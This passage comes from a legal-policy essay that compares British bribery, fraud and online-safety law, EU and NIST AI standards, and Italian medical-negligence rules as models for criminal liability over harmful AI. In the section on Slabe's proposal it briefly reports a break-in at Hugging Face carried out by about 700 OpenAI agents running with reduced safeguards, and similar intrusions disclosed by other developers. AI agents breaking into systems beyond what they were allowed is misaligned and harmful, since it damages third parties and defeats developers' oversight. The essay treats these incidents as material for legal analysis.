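At trial Skansen argued that such a small firm did not need an elaborate system. Its general policies required honest dealing, and one was on a laminated card on the office wall. Several people had to approve each invoice, the contracts prohibited bribery, and the company had stopped the largest payment. The prosecution replied that Skansen had kept few records of its efforts, trained nobody, put nobody in charge of preventing bribery and changed nothing when the Act took effect. The jury convicted.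 The company was by then dormant and had no assets, so the judge could only give it an absolute discharge, which is a conviction without punishment.

Jurors give no reasons, and the judge did not comment on what precautions would have been adequate. So other companies could learn only from the prosecutor's arguments, several of which were about missing records. Yet a suspicious chief executive, rather than a signed policy, stopped the managing director's attempt to make the third payment.

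The decision to prosecute is harder to defend than the verdict. The managing director had paid the bribes himself, and senior managers involved in the scheme had approved the invoices, so the jury could reasonably find the ordinary checks inadequate. But the authorities knew about the bribes only because new managers had reported them. The CPS justified the expense of convicting an empty company as a way to "send a message" to the industry. Barry and Richard (2018), in *Killing a corpse and a shot in the foot*, doubted that the case taught anything about anti-bribery policies, and CMS thought it might discourage companies from reporting themselves.

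### Settlements have replaced trials

Prosecutors have settled most section 7 cases through deferred prosecution agreements. Under such an agreement, the prosecutor charges a company but suspends the case while the company pays a penalty and improves its controls. A judge must find that the agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate.

Macfarlanes' *Bribery Act 2010* reports 99 convictions under the Act in its first decade, only two of them under section 7. One was Skansen's, and the other was that of Sweett Group, a construction services company that pleaded guilty and had to pay £2.25 million (Burness Paull's *First company convicted under Section 7 of UK Bribery Act*). WilmerHale's *Bribery Act 2010* (2021) counts six settlements involving section 7 over much the same period, two-thirds of all such agreements to that date.

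Later convictions also came from guilty pleas. Petrofac, an oil services company, admitted seven counts in October 2021 and was fined about £47 million, and three smaller companies pleaded guilty in April 2022, according to *Enforcement trends*. The gambling company Entain settled four counts in 2023, but prosecutors reached no agreements of any kind in 2024 or 2025.

The defence company Ultra Electronics ended that gap on 1 May 2026, when it accepted that it had lacked adequate procedures and agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Ultra Electronics Holdings Limited (formerly plc)*. Ultra had reported itself in 2018, so the case took eight years to resolve despite the company's co-operation.

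Because companies settle, courts have barely tested what "adequate" means. A company with a plausible defence may still prefer to settle, because a conviction can bar it from public contracts. A second jury may consider the defence in June 2027, when United Insurance Brokers is due to stand trial over alleged bribes in Ecuador (MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*).

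The SFO has tried to make reporting safer since Skansen. Under its 2025 guidance, a company that reports itself and co-operates fully can expect to be invited to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement unless the circumstances are exceptional. But as DLA Piper (2025) point out, a company that does not report itself but co-operates later may also get an agreement, which reduces the incentive to report.

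Before the fraud offence took effect, Nick Ephgrave, then director of the SFO, said of companies that had not prepared, "we're coming after them." One year after it took effect, the offence had not featured in any publicised case, according to Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026). A year is too short to judge the offence, given how long these investigations take.

Prosecutors may also prefer to use a rule, in force since 29 June 2026, that lets them hold a company responsible for any type of offence a senior manager commits within the scope of his or her authority. They need not prove that the manager meant to benefit the company, and the company's procedures are no defence. A compliance defence attached to one offence protects a company less when prosecutors can charge the same events under another. An AI statute would have the same weakness unless its drafters considered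 which existing crimes might also apply.

### What companies changed, and what small firms found hard

Section 7 led many organisations to completely overhaul their compliance programmes, according to Mondaq's *Bribery Act 2010*. The same article quotes the OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors anti-bribery laws, as finding "substantial progress" in British companies' anti-corruption measures. Firms seem to have started similar work on fraud. Irwin Mitchell's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* reports greater awareness and better compliance efforts, although no charges had yet been publicly reported. Law firms sell compliance advice and may overstate the change, and betterCompliance programmes do not by themselves show that crime has fallen.

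Small firms changed much less. In a 2015 government survey, a third of the small and medium-sized firms questioned had not heard of the Act. Of those that had, just under three-quarters did not know about the guidance on adequate procedures, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *The Bribery Act 2010*. So fewer than one in five of the firms surveyed knew about both. Firms that had never heard of the Act could still be convicted under it, though it could hardly have changed their precautions.

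The first company to contest a section 7 charge had 30 employees, although ministers had not expected smaller companies to be a main focus of enforcement. A firm that size may have no lawyer or compliance officer, and everyone may report to the person who is breaking the law. Parliament avoided much of this problem in 2023 by limiting the fraud offence to large organisations. A similar limit would suit an AI offence aimed at frontier developers, though a small company can also release a dangerous agent.

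### Slabe's version for AI

Slabe takes section 199 as his template. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
- The defendant developed and deployed the system, either by releasing it or by using it internally.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from "causing or materially assisting or encouraging such harm". Nobody would have to show that the system intended anything. Diamantis would treat AI systems as employees, so a court would have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which Slabe thinks could be difficult to prove.

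Slabe's offence is harsher than its model, section 199, in one important way. Under section 199, the prosecution must first prove that a human being committed fraud to benefit the company or its clients. Slabe's offence requires harm instead of a human crime, and the harm may be accidental. The prosecution could therefore complete its case without proving that anyone had done anything wrong, and blame would be considered only as part of the company's defence.

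Slabe's outline leaves important points open. It first requires the system to have "caused" the harm, but later says the prosecution could prove that it "materially contributed". The wider wording might cover a chatbot that answered a gunman's questions. Slabe also describes the defence both as "reasonable precautions" and as "all reasonable care", which is more demanding. A company that builds a risky agent on someone else's model would escape liability because it had not developed the system, unless courts treated the agent as a new system. But a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could face a charge after a stranger removes its safeguards.

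The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how a case might go. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to an investigation that Slabe cites. OpenAI had developed the agents and was using them internally, so the second element would be easy to prove. The first might be harder, because the damage was contained and Slabe does not say how high the threshold should be. If the threshold was met, OpenAI would have to prove that it was reasonable to run those agents with reduced safeguards in that environment.

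OpenAI's lawyers could argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures. A prosecutor would answer that the whole industry was careless. Ministers have a duty to publish guidance on the section 199 offence, which would give the jury somewhere to start. Slabe's outline includes no such duty, and no protection for a company that reports itself. Anthropic found its intrusions by reviewing its own tests, and after Skansen a cautious lawyer might advise against such a review.

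Slabe expects few convictions and says the purpose is to change the industry's behaviour. The British experience partly supports him, since companies rewrote their procedures despite very few convictions. It gives less support to his hope that a prosecution would become a public trial of the safeguards, because most companies settled or pleaded guilty, and part of the process can take place in private, as the first hearing on Ultra's agreement did.

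### Is strict criminal liability worse?

Slabe accepts strict liability for damages and for regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline. He rejects it for his main offence because convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. A strict liability offence could also discourage useful work, and he doubts Congress would pass one.

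The point about condemnation is sound, but it also counts against his own reversal of the burden of proof. Under his offence, a conviction might mean only that a company had failed to prove its innocence. Rejecting strict liability does not settle who should prove fault, since a legislature could instead require the prosecution to prove negligence.

An invented example shows how each choice affects incentives. A careful laboratory has a 3% chance of causing a serious incident and a careless one has a 30% chance. Every incident leads to a trial. As before, a conviction costs 300 and the projects are worth 5 and 8, but these figures now apply to the company. If the company must prove its care, a careful laboratory fails to do so in 30% of trials and a careless one in 95%. If the prosecution must prove carelessness instead, it convicts the careful laboratory in 5% of trials and the careless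 one in 50%.

| Rule | Expected sanction, careful | Expected sanction, careless |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 9 | 90 |
| Developer must prove care | 2.7 | 85.5 |
| Prosecution must prove carelessness | 0.45 | 45 |

Only strict liability stops the careful project, which supports Slabe's position. But his defence would also stop it if careful laboratories expected to prove their care less than about 44% of the time. A laboratory might well be that pessimistic, since there is no guidance and only one jury verdict on the British defence. The table also doesn't support reversing the burden of proof, because the careless project stops under all three rules.

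That changes if prosecutions are rare. If only one incident in ten led to a trial, every figure would fall to a tenth of its value. The careful project would then go ahead under any of the rules. The careless one would stop under strict liability (9) and, barely, under Slabe's rule (8.55), but would go ahead if the prosecution had to prove carelessness (4.5). Rare enforcement is therefore the best practical argument for reversing the burden of proof. It also removes the argument that strict liability overdeters, so Slabe must rely mainly on the injustice of condemning a careful company.

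American law supports Slabe's proposal less than he suggests. He cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, but that crime requires the failure to be wilful. Under *Park*, an officer who claimed to have been powerless only had to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Slabe's proposal would not require wilfulness, nor would it let a company raise its defence merely by producing some evidence and leave the burden of proof on the prosecution.

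### What an offence for executives would need

The offences in section 7, section 199 and Slabe's proposal apply to organisations, so no executive could go to prison for them. The contents list of the *Bribery Act 2010* shows that its rule on senior officers' liability for their company's offences covers the ordinary bribery offences but not section 7. This matters less in a bribery case, because prosecutors can charge the people who paid the bribe, but when an AI system causes harm by itself, there may be no human offender to charge.

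A legislature that wanted to hold executives criminally liable would first have to identify those responsible. It could require each developer to name the person responsible for approving releases and internal tests, as British banks do for their senior managers. The prosecution should then have to prove that this person had the power to prevent the harm. Otherwise, a head of safety could be tried even if the chief executive had overruled them.

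It would also have to choose a level of fault. It could require consent or connivance, as the law on abuse-image tools does for officers, or recklessness, or only negligence, as the Australian workplace offences do. For a new technology with no settled standard of care, requiring recklessness is safer than requiring only negligence, although it rewards executives who avoid bad news.

Suppose a statute made it an offence for an executive to consent to the company's offence. The company might be guilty only because it could not prove that its precautions were reasonable, and the executive would then face prison because of that failure. The executive may have left the company before the trial and lost access to its records. In that case, the usual argument for reversing the burden of proof, that the defendant has the best access to the evidence, would not apply. A fair statute would require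 the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt, in its case against the executive, that the precautions were inadequate.

Executives also cannot use deferred prosecution agreements, which are available only to organisations. A company can negotiate one by handing over evidence about its managers, whether or not a jury would convict them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Review of the UK Bribery Act 2010* (2019) noted the conflicting outcomes in the Tesco and Rolls-Royce cases, where the companies settled but prosecutors convicted no individual. An executive charged with an AI offence could therefore find that the company had already accepted, in a public document, that its precautions were inadequate.

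## Following an official code: Britain's Online Safety Act and AI safety standards

The *Online Safety Act 2023* gives official guidance much more legal weight than Britain's bribery and fraud laws do. Ofcom writes codes of practice for websites, apps and search engines, and a service that follows the relevant parts of a code is deemed to have met the corresponding duty. Managers can also be imprisoned for some offences under the Act, so it is an example of how deemed compliance and personal criminal liability work together in one statute.

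### What a service gains by following a code

The Act's duties are broad. A social network, for example, must run proportionate systems to keep users away from illegal content and take it down. Companies could reasonably disagree about what this involves, so Ofcom's codes list specific measures, such as comparing uploads with a database of known abuse images. The codes are generally more demanding for large and risky services than for small, safe ones.

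Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a provider of a regulated user-to-user or search service "is to be treated as complying" with a duty if it uses the measures that a code recommends for that duty and that are relevant to its service. Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, which explains the first codes on illegal content, calls this a "safe harbour". The protection is conclusive, so Ofcom cannot fine the provider for breaching the duty even if the recommended measures later prove too weak.

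Providers can choose other methods, but they must then record what they did, explain how it meets the duty, and have particular regard to users' privacy and lawful free expression. Ofcom decides whether they have complied, and must consider how far the alternative measures extend across the service. A provider that does this is not presumed to be in breach, but it cannot be certain that it has complied. Google and the trade body techUK told Ofcom they feared penalties for services that used alternatives, and Meta asked for more than one way to qualify under each measure.

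Section 49 does not cover a provider's duties to assess risks and to answer Ofcom's requests for information, so following a code does not satisfy them. Both omissions are sensible because a regulator writing general rules cannot know what is wrong with a particular company's product, and it cannot supervise a company that withholds information.

### From a broken duty to a prison sentence

Failing to protect users is not in itself a crime under the Act. Suppose a platform does too little about child abuse images. One of its managers could go to prison for that only after five things had happened:

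1. **Breach.** The platform fails to meet a duty, and has not followed the code measures that would have protected it.
2. **Provisional notice.** Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, gives its reasons and allows the platform to respond.
3. **Confirmation decision.** Ofcom considers the response, is satisfied that there is a breach and orders specific steps by a reasonable deadline. It must also explain the right of appeal and the consequences of disobeying.
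4. **The company's offence.** The platform fails, "without reasonable excuse", to take a step that Ofcom ordered.
5. **The manager's offence.** The prosecution proves that a director, manager or similar officer consented to the company's offence, connived in it or allowed it through neglect.

*OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, the part of the Act that creates the company's offence, sets a maximum sentence of two years. This penalty applies only to disobeying orders that concern child sexual abuse, certain duties to keep children away from pornography and other harmful content, and, since June 2026, intimate images shared without consent. Disobeying an order that concerns only terrorist content or fraud is not an offence under this section, although Ofcom can ask a civil court for an injunction. Breaking an injunction is contempt of court, for which a director can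 also go to prison.

A company that follows the code is treated as having met its duty, so Ofcom has no breach to confirm and no order to make, and nobody can commit the later offences. Deemed compliance therefore protects managers from prison as well as the company from fines, even though section 49 does not mention crime.

A company outside the safe harbour also receives two written notices, a chance to argue its case and a deadline before prosecutors can act. Ofcom puts its demands in writing before criminal liability begins, which removes most of the uncertainty that causes overcompliance in Calfee and Craswell's model.

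The fifth step is less protective than it appears, because the *Online Safety Act 2023* punishes officers for neglect. Parliament left neglect out of the 2026 offence on tools for making abuse images. A director who carelessly missed Ofcom's deadline could therefore be guilty without meaning to defy the regulator. But that neglect would concern a specific written order, which is much narrower than poor supervision of a whole product.

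The Act does not specify who must prove a reasonable excuse for disobeying an order. English courts have often required the prosecution to disprove an excuse once the defendant has produced some evidence of it, which would put a lighter burden on the defendant than Kidron's rejected chatbot offence. Ofcom can also end the company's risk of prosecution by issuing a penalty notice for the disobedience. The bar on prosecution protects "the person" fined, so it does not clearly protect the company's officers.

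Requiring a regulator's order before there can be an offence suits a continuing harm that a company can still correct. It would work badly for a frontier model that caused a catastrophe days after release, because the first catastrophe would never be an offence. An AI statute built this way would need to let the regulator give its order before release, or add a separate offence that did not require one.

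### The manager who answers for information

Managers face a more direct risk of prosecution when Ofcom asks their company for information. The request can require the company to name a senior manager. Under section 110 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, that manager commits an offence if the company commits one of four information offences and the manager "has failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent it. The four offences are failing to comply with the request, giving false information, supplying information in encrypted form, and destroying or tampering with information.

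The prosecution has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps, because that failure is part of the definition of this offence. Slabe's proposal and the Lords' chatbot defence would put that burden on the accused. Section 110 also has three narrow defences, for managers who did not know the company had named them, were not senior managers at the time, or had held the post too briefly to act. Which of the last two is available depends on the offence. To raise any of the three, the manager only has to produce some evidence for it.

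If the company simply fails to comply with a request, prosecutors must wait until Ofcom has issued a confirmation decision and the deadline it sets has passed. They cannot charge the manager if Ofcom has already fined the company for that failure. They need not wait in cases of false answers or destroyed records, presumably because a second chance would reward the deceit.

A similar offence could work well for AI safety tests. Experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough, but an executive can usually find out whether the test results sent to a regulator are genuine. The offence would punish concealment without requiring a jury to settle the experts' dispute. It would not give a company any reason to run the tests, so the law would also need to require them.

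### Executives and intimate images

In 2026 Parliament added a duty on intimate images to the Act. Platforms must design their systems to remove an image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours, after the person in it, or someone acting for them, reports that it was shared without consent. Search engines have a similar duty. The rules also cover images that only appear to show a real person, including AI-generated ones.

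*Online Safety* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that executives' personal liability over such images arises from failure to comply with an Ofcom confirmation decision. An executive whose platform misses the 48-hour limit once has therefore committed no offence. One missed image does not necessarily put the company in breach either, because the duty concerns "proportionate systems and processes". The offence is narrower than the one described in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026), which said the plan would expose executives to criminal liability where their companies fail to remove the images.

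Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who presented the final version to the Lords, said senior executives "could be personally criminally liable", according to Parallel Parliament. The text adds orders about intimate images to the list that a company must obey. It does not mention executives, but the Online Safety Act's general rule on officers then applies. Sections 100 and 101 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which made the change, came into force on 29 June 2026.

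The 48-hour deadline could make platforms delete lawful pictures, including news photographs, whenever somebody complains. Parliament tried to limit this by requiring the person reporting to declare that the report is made in good faith and true to the best of their knowledge. The duty also does not apply if the provider considers that the image is not an illegal intimate image, or that the person reporting has no right to complain on the subject's behalf. These exceptions let a careful platform refuse a false report, but deleting the picture will often be cheaper than investigating it.

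### When the code becomes a ceiling

Companies and campaigners told Ofcom that the safe harbour could weaken safety. Airbnb argued that prescriptive codes might lead a service to adopt a recommended measure instead of investing in a more effective one of its own. The children's charities Barnardo's and the NSPCC were among those who worried that services would have no incentive to go beyond the codes and might withdraw protections they already had.

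Several civil society groups also pointed out that a provider's own assessment may identify a risk that the code contains no measure against. The provider can leave that risk untreated and still count as compliant if it adopts everything the code recommends. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, proposed adding a measure for every provider to address all the risks it had found.

Suppose a code for chatbots recommended testing in English, and a developer's own tests showed that its model gave bomb-making advice in Welsh. The developer could adopt every measure in the code, record the Welsh result in its risk assessment and release the model. If section 49 applied, Ofcom could not treat that as a breach of the duty on illegal content.

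The Act partly addresses defective risk assessments. If Ofcom finds that a provider failed in its duty to assess risk, and discovers a serious risk that the provider has not effectively managed, it can treat the provider as though its assessment had identified that risk. This power does not help in the Welsh example, because that developer found and recorded the risk.

Ofcom's main answer was that it needed enforceable codes quickly and could improve them later. It described its method as "banking what we already have, and building further over time". It included measures that respondents suggested where it had enough evidence, and planned to consult on others in spring 2025. Ofcom also pointed out that some measures, such as those on content moderation and governance, apply to all kinds of illegal harm. 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, complained in *Holes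 not fixed* that Ofcom had "broadly dismissed" the danger of a race to the bottom.

Parliament, not Ofcom, made the codes a safe harbour. It also required code measures to be clear and detailed enough for providers to understand what to do. An instruction to "address all risks" would close the gap the campaigners identified, but it would bring back much of the uncertainty the codes are meant to remove.

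A compromise would be to withdraw the protection for any serious risk that a provider knew about and did not address. Providers might then write vaguer risk assessments. That would be risky for them under the British Act, because following a code does not excuse a poor assessment. The same exception would be more dangerous in a law that did not separately enforce the duty to look for risks.

The critics made most of these objections before the first codes took effect, so they were predicting how companies would behave. The wording of section 49 certainly leaves a gap for risks that no measure in the codes addresses. That doesn't establish whether many companies have withdrawn protections, and reputation, advertisers and foreign laws may all stop them from doing so.

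### What the November 2026 codes changed

On 16 November 2026 ministers laid before Parliament amendments to four codes, together with a new code on proactive technology, meaning tools that search for illegal content without waiting for a complaint. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, gave the government's account of the changes, which include these recommendations:

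- Relevant services should use tools that detect child abuse images nobody has previously identified.
- Pornography sites that host users' content should compare it with databases of known abuse images, and services should use the same technique against terrorist material.
- Providers should ban users who share child sexual abuse content, and keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommendation feeds while they assess it.
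- If a provider does not apply its protections against grooming to everyone, it should use highly effective age checks to find the accounts that need them.

The first recommendation closes a gap, because a database of known images cannot catch new ones, and generative AI can produce new ones in unlimited numbers. But the detection tools will apply only to content that users share publicly, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

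Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) told sites and apps that they "must introduce more robust measures". A provider may legally use an alternative, but companies are likely to treat the measures as mandatory because they lose the certainty of being compliant if they depart from the code.

Ofcom dropped a proposal to recommend automated detection of fraud. Martin reported that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for child abuse images, and that it will consult on other harms in spring 2027. A platform that knows it has many fraudulent posts can therefore stay within the safe harbour without installing automated detection, if it adopts the measures in the code. Ofcom's caution is reasonable if the tools would delete many innocent posts, but the critics' objection still applies to fraud.

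Ofcom proposed the measures in June 2025, and they should take effect about 20 months later, in February 2027, if neither House objects. That timetable makes it hard for protections to "keep pace with new technology", which Murray said the changes would help them do. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time, so a code that described particular tests for an AI model could be obsolete before it protected anyone.

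### The power to bring AI under the Act

The Online Safety Act already covers some chatbots, such as those that search the web. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations extending it to any internet service that can generate AI content. The power is for reducing risks from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI services to commit certain serious crimes ("priority offences"), and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. It took effect on 29 April 2026 but does not itself impose any duty on AI developers.

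Ministers could require AI services to assess risks and remove illegal content, as social networks must. They could give Ofcom its usual powers to investigate, fine and order changes, and let it write codes for AI companies. Since they can amend any part of the Act except its definition of harm, they could probably also extend the offence of disobeying Ofcom. A chief executive could then face prison under regulations that Parliament had approved but had no chance to amend line by line.

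If ministers bring AI services within the Act's existing categories, the safe harbour in section 49 will apply to them. If ministers instead write separate duties, they can authorise Ofcom to issue codes, but nothing in section 248 requires them to treat a developer that follows a code as compliant. Developers would therefore need to check whether any draft regulations include that protection.

Peers from several parties objected that the power was too broad. Lord Clement-Jones said it would be "a dangerous blank cheque" without specific assurances from ministers, and Lord Davies warned that a future government could use it to remove all regulation of AI, as Parallel Parliament records. Lord Russell, an independent peer who had served on the committee that examines such regulations, said the regulations were often of lamentable quality. These are good reasons to put any new prison offence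 in an Act of Parliament, where members can change the wording.

The power also does not cover some of the dangers that most worry frontier developers. Computer hacking was not on the list of priority offences when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act. Extending the Act to chatbots would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was using a public service to generate illegal content.

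### Standards for frontier AI

A legislature drafting an AI crime could instead point to a standard written for AI. The most developed official one is the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks including loss of human control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agree to define the level of risk they will accept, decide whether the model stays within it, and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

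Under the EU's AI Act, developers who sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate that they have met their duties. Those who don't sign have to show that they comply in some other adequate way. This resembles the British choice between a code and alternative measures, but the protection is weaker. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find a signatory in breach.

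Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, it must take into account commitments made under the code. These fines are administrative penalties on companies. Following the code does not bar a prosecution under any member state's criminal law, although a defendant could cite compliance as evidence of care. Illinois's SB 3444 would have treated a developer that agreed to be bound by the European rules as compliant, which would have given those rules more force than they have in Europe.

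Under the AI Act, the code is meant to be replaced by harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that a developer who meets the standard has met the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

That limit is an improvement on section 49. If a standard omits a danger, the developer has no presumption to rely on and must show by other means that it has dealt with that danger. The main weakness is delay. The first AI standard to reach public enquiry, a draft on quality management, did so only in October 2025. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The draft standards mainly covered high-risk uses such as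 recruitment, not frontier models. Like the code, a harmonised standard protects against regulatory penalties but does not prevent a criminal charge.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as deliberately encouraging suicide or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. Civil penalties are up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot correct.

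Under the Texas Act, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, or with another recognised framework. It can also escape liability without following NIST if it discovers the violation through outside feedback or adversarial testing. Lawyers often describe the Act more broadly, as a safe harbour for companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework.

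Rewarding companies that find their own violations is a good idea, which Slabe's proposal lacks. In Texas, a developer that looks for problems gains a defence, whereas under a plain recklessness offence it creates evidence against itself. But the defence matters less than it would for a broad crime, because the main Texas bans require intent, and a merely careless developer has usually not violated them. The defence also applies only to the Texas Act's civil penalties, so it would not prevent a criminal prosecution for the same conduct.

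| Standard | Position in late 2026 | Effect of following it | Liability it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's codes | In force, with amendments before Parliament | Provider counts as meeting the duty | Regulatory fines, and offences that depend on breaching that duty |
| EU code of practice | In use, with fines possible since August | Helps to show compliance, but not conclusively | Regulatory fines only |
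| EU harmonised standards | Late, and mainly about high-risk uses | Presumption for the requirements covered | Regulatory penalties only |
| NIST framework in Texas | In force since January | Defence if an internal review finds the violation | Civil penalties only |

Neither the NIST framework nor the EU code is ready to be a complete defence to a serious AI crime. The NIST framework is voluntary advice on how to organise risk management, and it sets no minimum standard for compliance. Two companies could both substantially follow it, and one could still release a far more dangerous model than the other. The EU code is closer to what a criminal statute would need because it covers catastrophic risks, but it lets each developer set its own threshold for acceptable risk.

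A court could still use either as evidence. A jury might hear that a developer followed the European code, but the prosecution could then argue that the developer's threshold was absurdly high or that its engineers had found a danger missing from the code. This gives a careful developer less certainty than section 49 does, but it allows a court to question a developer's failure to address a risk it knew about.

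Drafters would also have to choose which version of a standard to cite. Texas refers to the latest version of NIST's profile, so a federal agency can change the scope of a Texas defence without a vote in Texas. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan*, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework, so politics as well as new research can alter such a document. Citing a fixed version would keep later revisions from changing the law, but the legislature would then have to amend the offence each time the science of testing advanced.

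## Italy: doctors who follow guidelines, and the AI offences ordered in 2025

Medicine has the detailed, published standards that frontier AI lacks. Since 2012 Italy has used them to protect doctors from criminal conviction, though judges and Parliament have changed the protection several times. In 2026 the government used part of this approach in a new AI offence, but left out the standards.

### Why lawmakers wanted to protect doctors

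An Italian doctor whose mistake kills a patient may be guilty of negligent homicide, which carries up to five years in prison. Ordinary negligence is normally enough for a conviction. Families often begin with a criminal complaint because the prosecutor then obtains the expert evidence and the family can claim damages within the criminal case. Doctors' organisations commonly say that about 97% of such cases end without a conviction, which would give most doctors more reason to fear the investigation than the sentence.

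Lawmakers blamed this fear for defensive medicine, in which doctors choose care to avoid legal trouble and not because the patient needs it. A doctor may order a scan that will probably show nothing, or refuse to operate on a patient who is likely to die. Refusals are harder to detect because hospitals record every scan but often have no record of an operation that a surgeon decided not to offer.

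*Why Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Catino, 2011) reports a survey of 307 Italian doctors. About 78% said they had practised defensive medicine at least once in the previous month. About 61% had ordered more tests than necessary, and 26% had excluded high-risk patients from certain treatments. *Prevalence and Costs of Defensive Medicine* (Panella and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of 1,313 doctors and puts the cost at about 10% of Italy's health spending.

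Both studies rely on doctors' accounts of their own motives. Doctors who worry about lawsuits may be more likely to answer the surveys, and all doctors have an interest in showing that the law does damage. A test can also be partly defensive and still help the patient. The surveys are good evidence that the fear is widespread, but the 10% figure is much less reliable. The surveys cannot separate fear of prosecution from fear of a civil claim, and only fear of prosecution would fall if Parliament changed the criminal law.

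### The Balduzzi law of 2012

The first attempt, named after the health minister Renato Balduzzi, exempted health professionals from criminal liability for slight negligence if they had followed guidelines and good practices "accredited by the scientific community". Patients could still sue for damages.

In *Cantore* (2013), the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for criminal cases, explained how a doctor could follow guidelines in general and still be negligent. The doctor might carry out a guideline badly, or miss signs that a particular patient needed something else. The law excused both mistakes if they were slight.

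Courts disagreed about which kinds of fault the law covered. Italian law distinguishes lack of professional skill (*imperizia*) from carelessness and from rashness. Early rulings tended to limit the protection to lack of skill, since guidelines mostly concern technique, but by 2016 the Court of Cassation was willing to apply it to carelessness too. The statute also had no list of accredited guidelines, so a doctor might rely on a document from a specialist society and learn only at trial whether the judge considered it authoritative.

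### Article 590-sexies and the 2018 ruling

Parliament replaced the rule with the Gelli-Bianco law of 2017, which added article 590-sexies to the criminal code. Under this article, a court cannot punish a health professional whose lack of skill kills or injures a patient if the professional followed the recommendations in officially published guidelines or, where no such guideline exists, recognised good clinical practice. In either case, the recommendations must have been suitable for the particular patient.

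The new law made it clearer which guidelines counted. Specialist societies and other bodies on a ministerial register write them, and the national health institute checks their method before publishing them. But the article no longer mentioned slight or gross negligence, and within months the Court of Cassation had read it in two incompatible ways. One panel would not excuse a doctor who applied a guideline badly, which left the article with almost no effect. Another excused even gross errors, provided the doctor had chosen the right guideline.

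The court's joint sections, which settle such conflicts, decided the matter in ruling no. 8770 of 2018, known as *Mariotti*. A neurosurgeon was accused of diagnosing compressed nerves at the base of the spine too late for the urgent operation the patient needed. The judges read a limit of slight fault back into the article and confined the protection to a slight lack of skill in carrying out a guideline that suited the patient.

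| Doctor's mistake | Under the 2012 law | Under article 590-sexies since the 2018 ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Slight lack of skill in carrying out a suitable guideline | Excused | Excused |
| Slight lack of skill in choosing the guideline | Excused | Punishable |
| Slight carelessness or rashness | Excused in later rulings | Punishable |
| Slight mistake where no guideline or good practice applies | Punishable | Punishable |
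| Gross lack of skill in carrying out a guideline | Punishable | Punishable |

Suppose a guideline recommends keyhole surgery to remove a gall bladder. One surgeon uses it on a suitable patient and damages a duct through a small lapse of technique. Article 590-sexies excuses that surgeon. Another surgeon operates perfectly but should have realised that scars from earlier surgery made the keyhole method unsuitable for the patient. That surgeon can still be criminally liable, even if the misjudgment was slight, because the article protects doctors only when the guideline suited the case.

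The court had a sound reason for this. A guideline describes what works for most patients, and protecting a doctor who applies it to everyone would reward following guidelines without medical judgment. But choosing the right treatment is often harder than carrying it out, so the law withholds protection for the decisions on which conscientious doctors are most likely to disagree.

The verdict can also depend on how a judge classifies the mistake. The article sometimes excuses poor skill but never poor attention, and a late diagnosis may be attributed to either. Doctors cannot know in advance which a judge will choose, so they have a reason to keep ordering extra scans.

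### The pandemic rule and the 2025 reform bill

In 2021, when doctors had few settled guidelines for treating COVID-19, Parliament made deaths and injuries caused by the emergency punishable only in cases of gross negligence, whether or not the doctor had followed a guideline. Judges had to consider how little scientists knew about the disease at the time, the shortage of staff and equipment, and the inexperience of staff working outside their specialism. Parliament later adopted a similar temporary rule for hospitals with serious staff shortages, and renewed it.

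The government proposed a permanent change on 4 September 2025. Under its bill, a professional who followed published guidelines or good practices would be punishable only for gross negligence. The protection would no longer be limited to lack of skill, so it would also cover slight carelessness. Judges assessing fault would have to consider factors such as emergencies, unavoidable shortages and missing, limited or contradictory scientific knowledge. It is unclear whether Parliament had passed the bill by December 2026.

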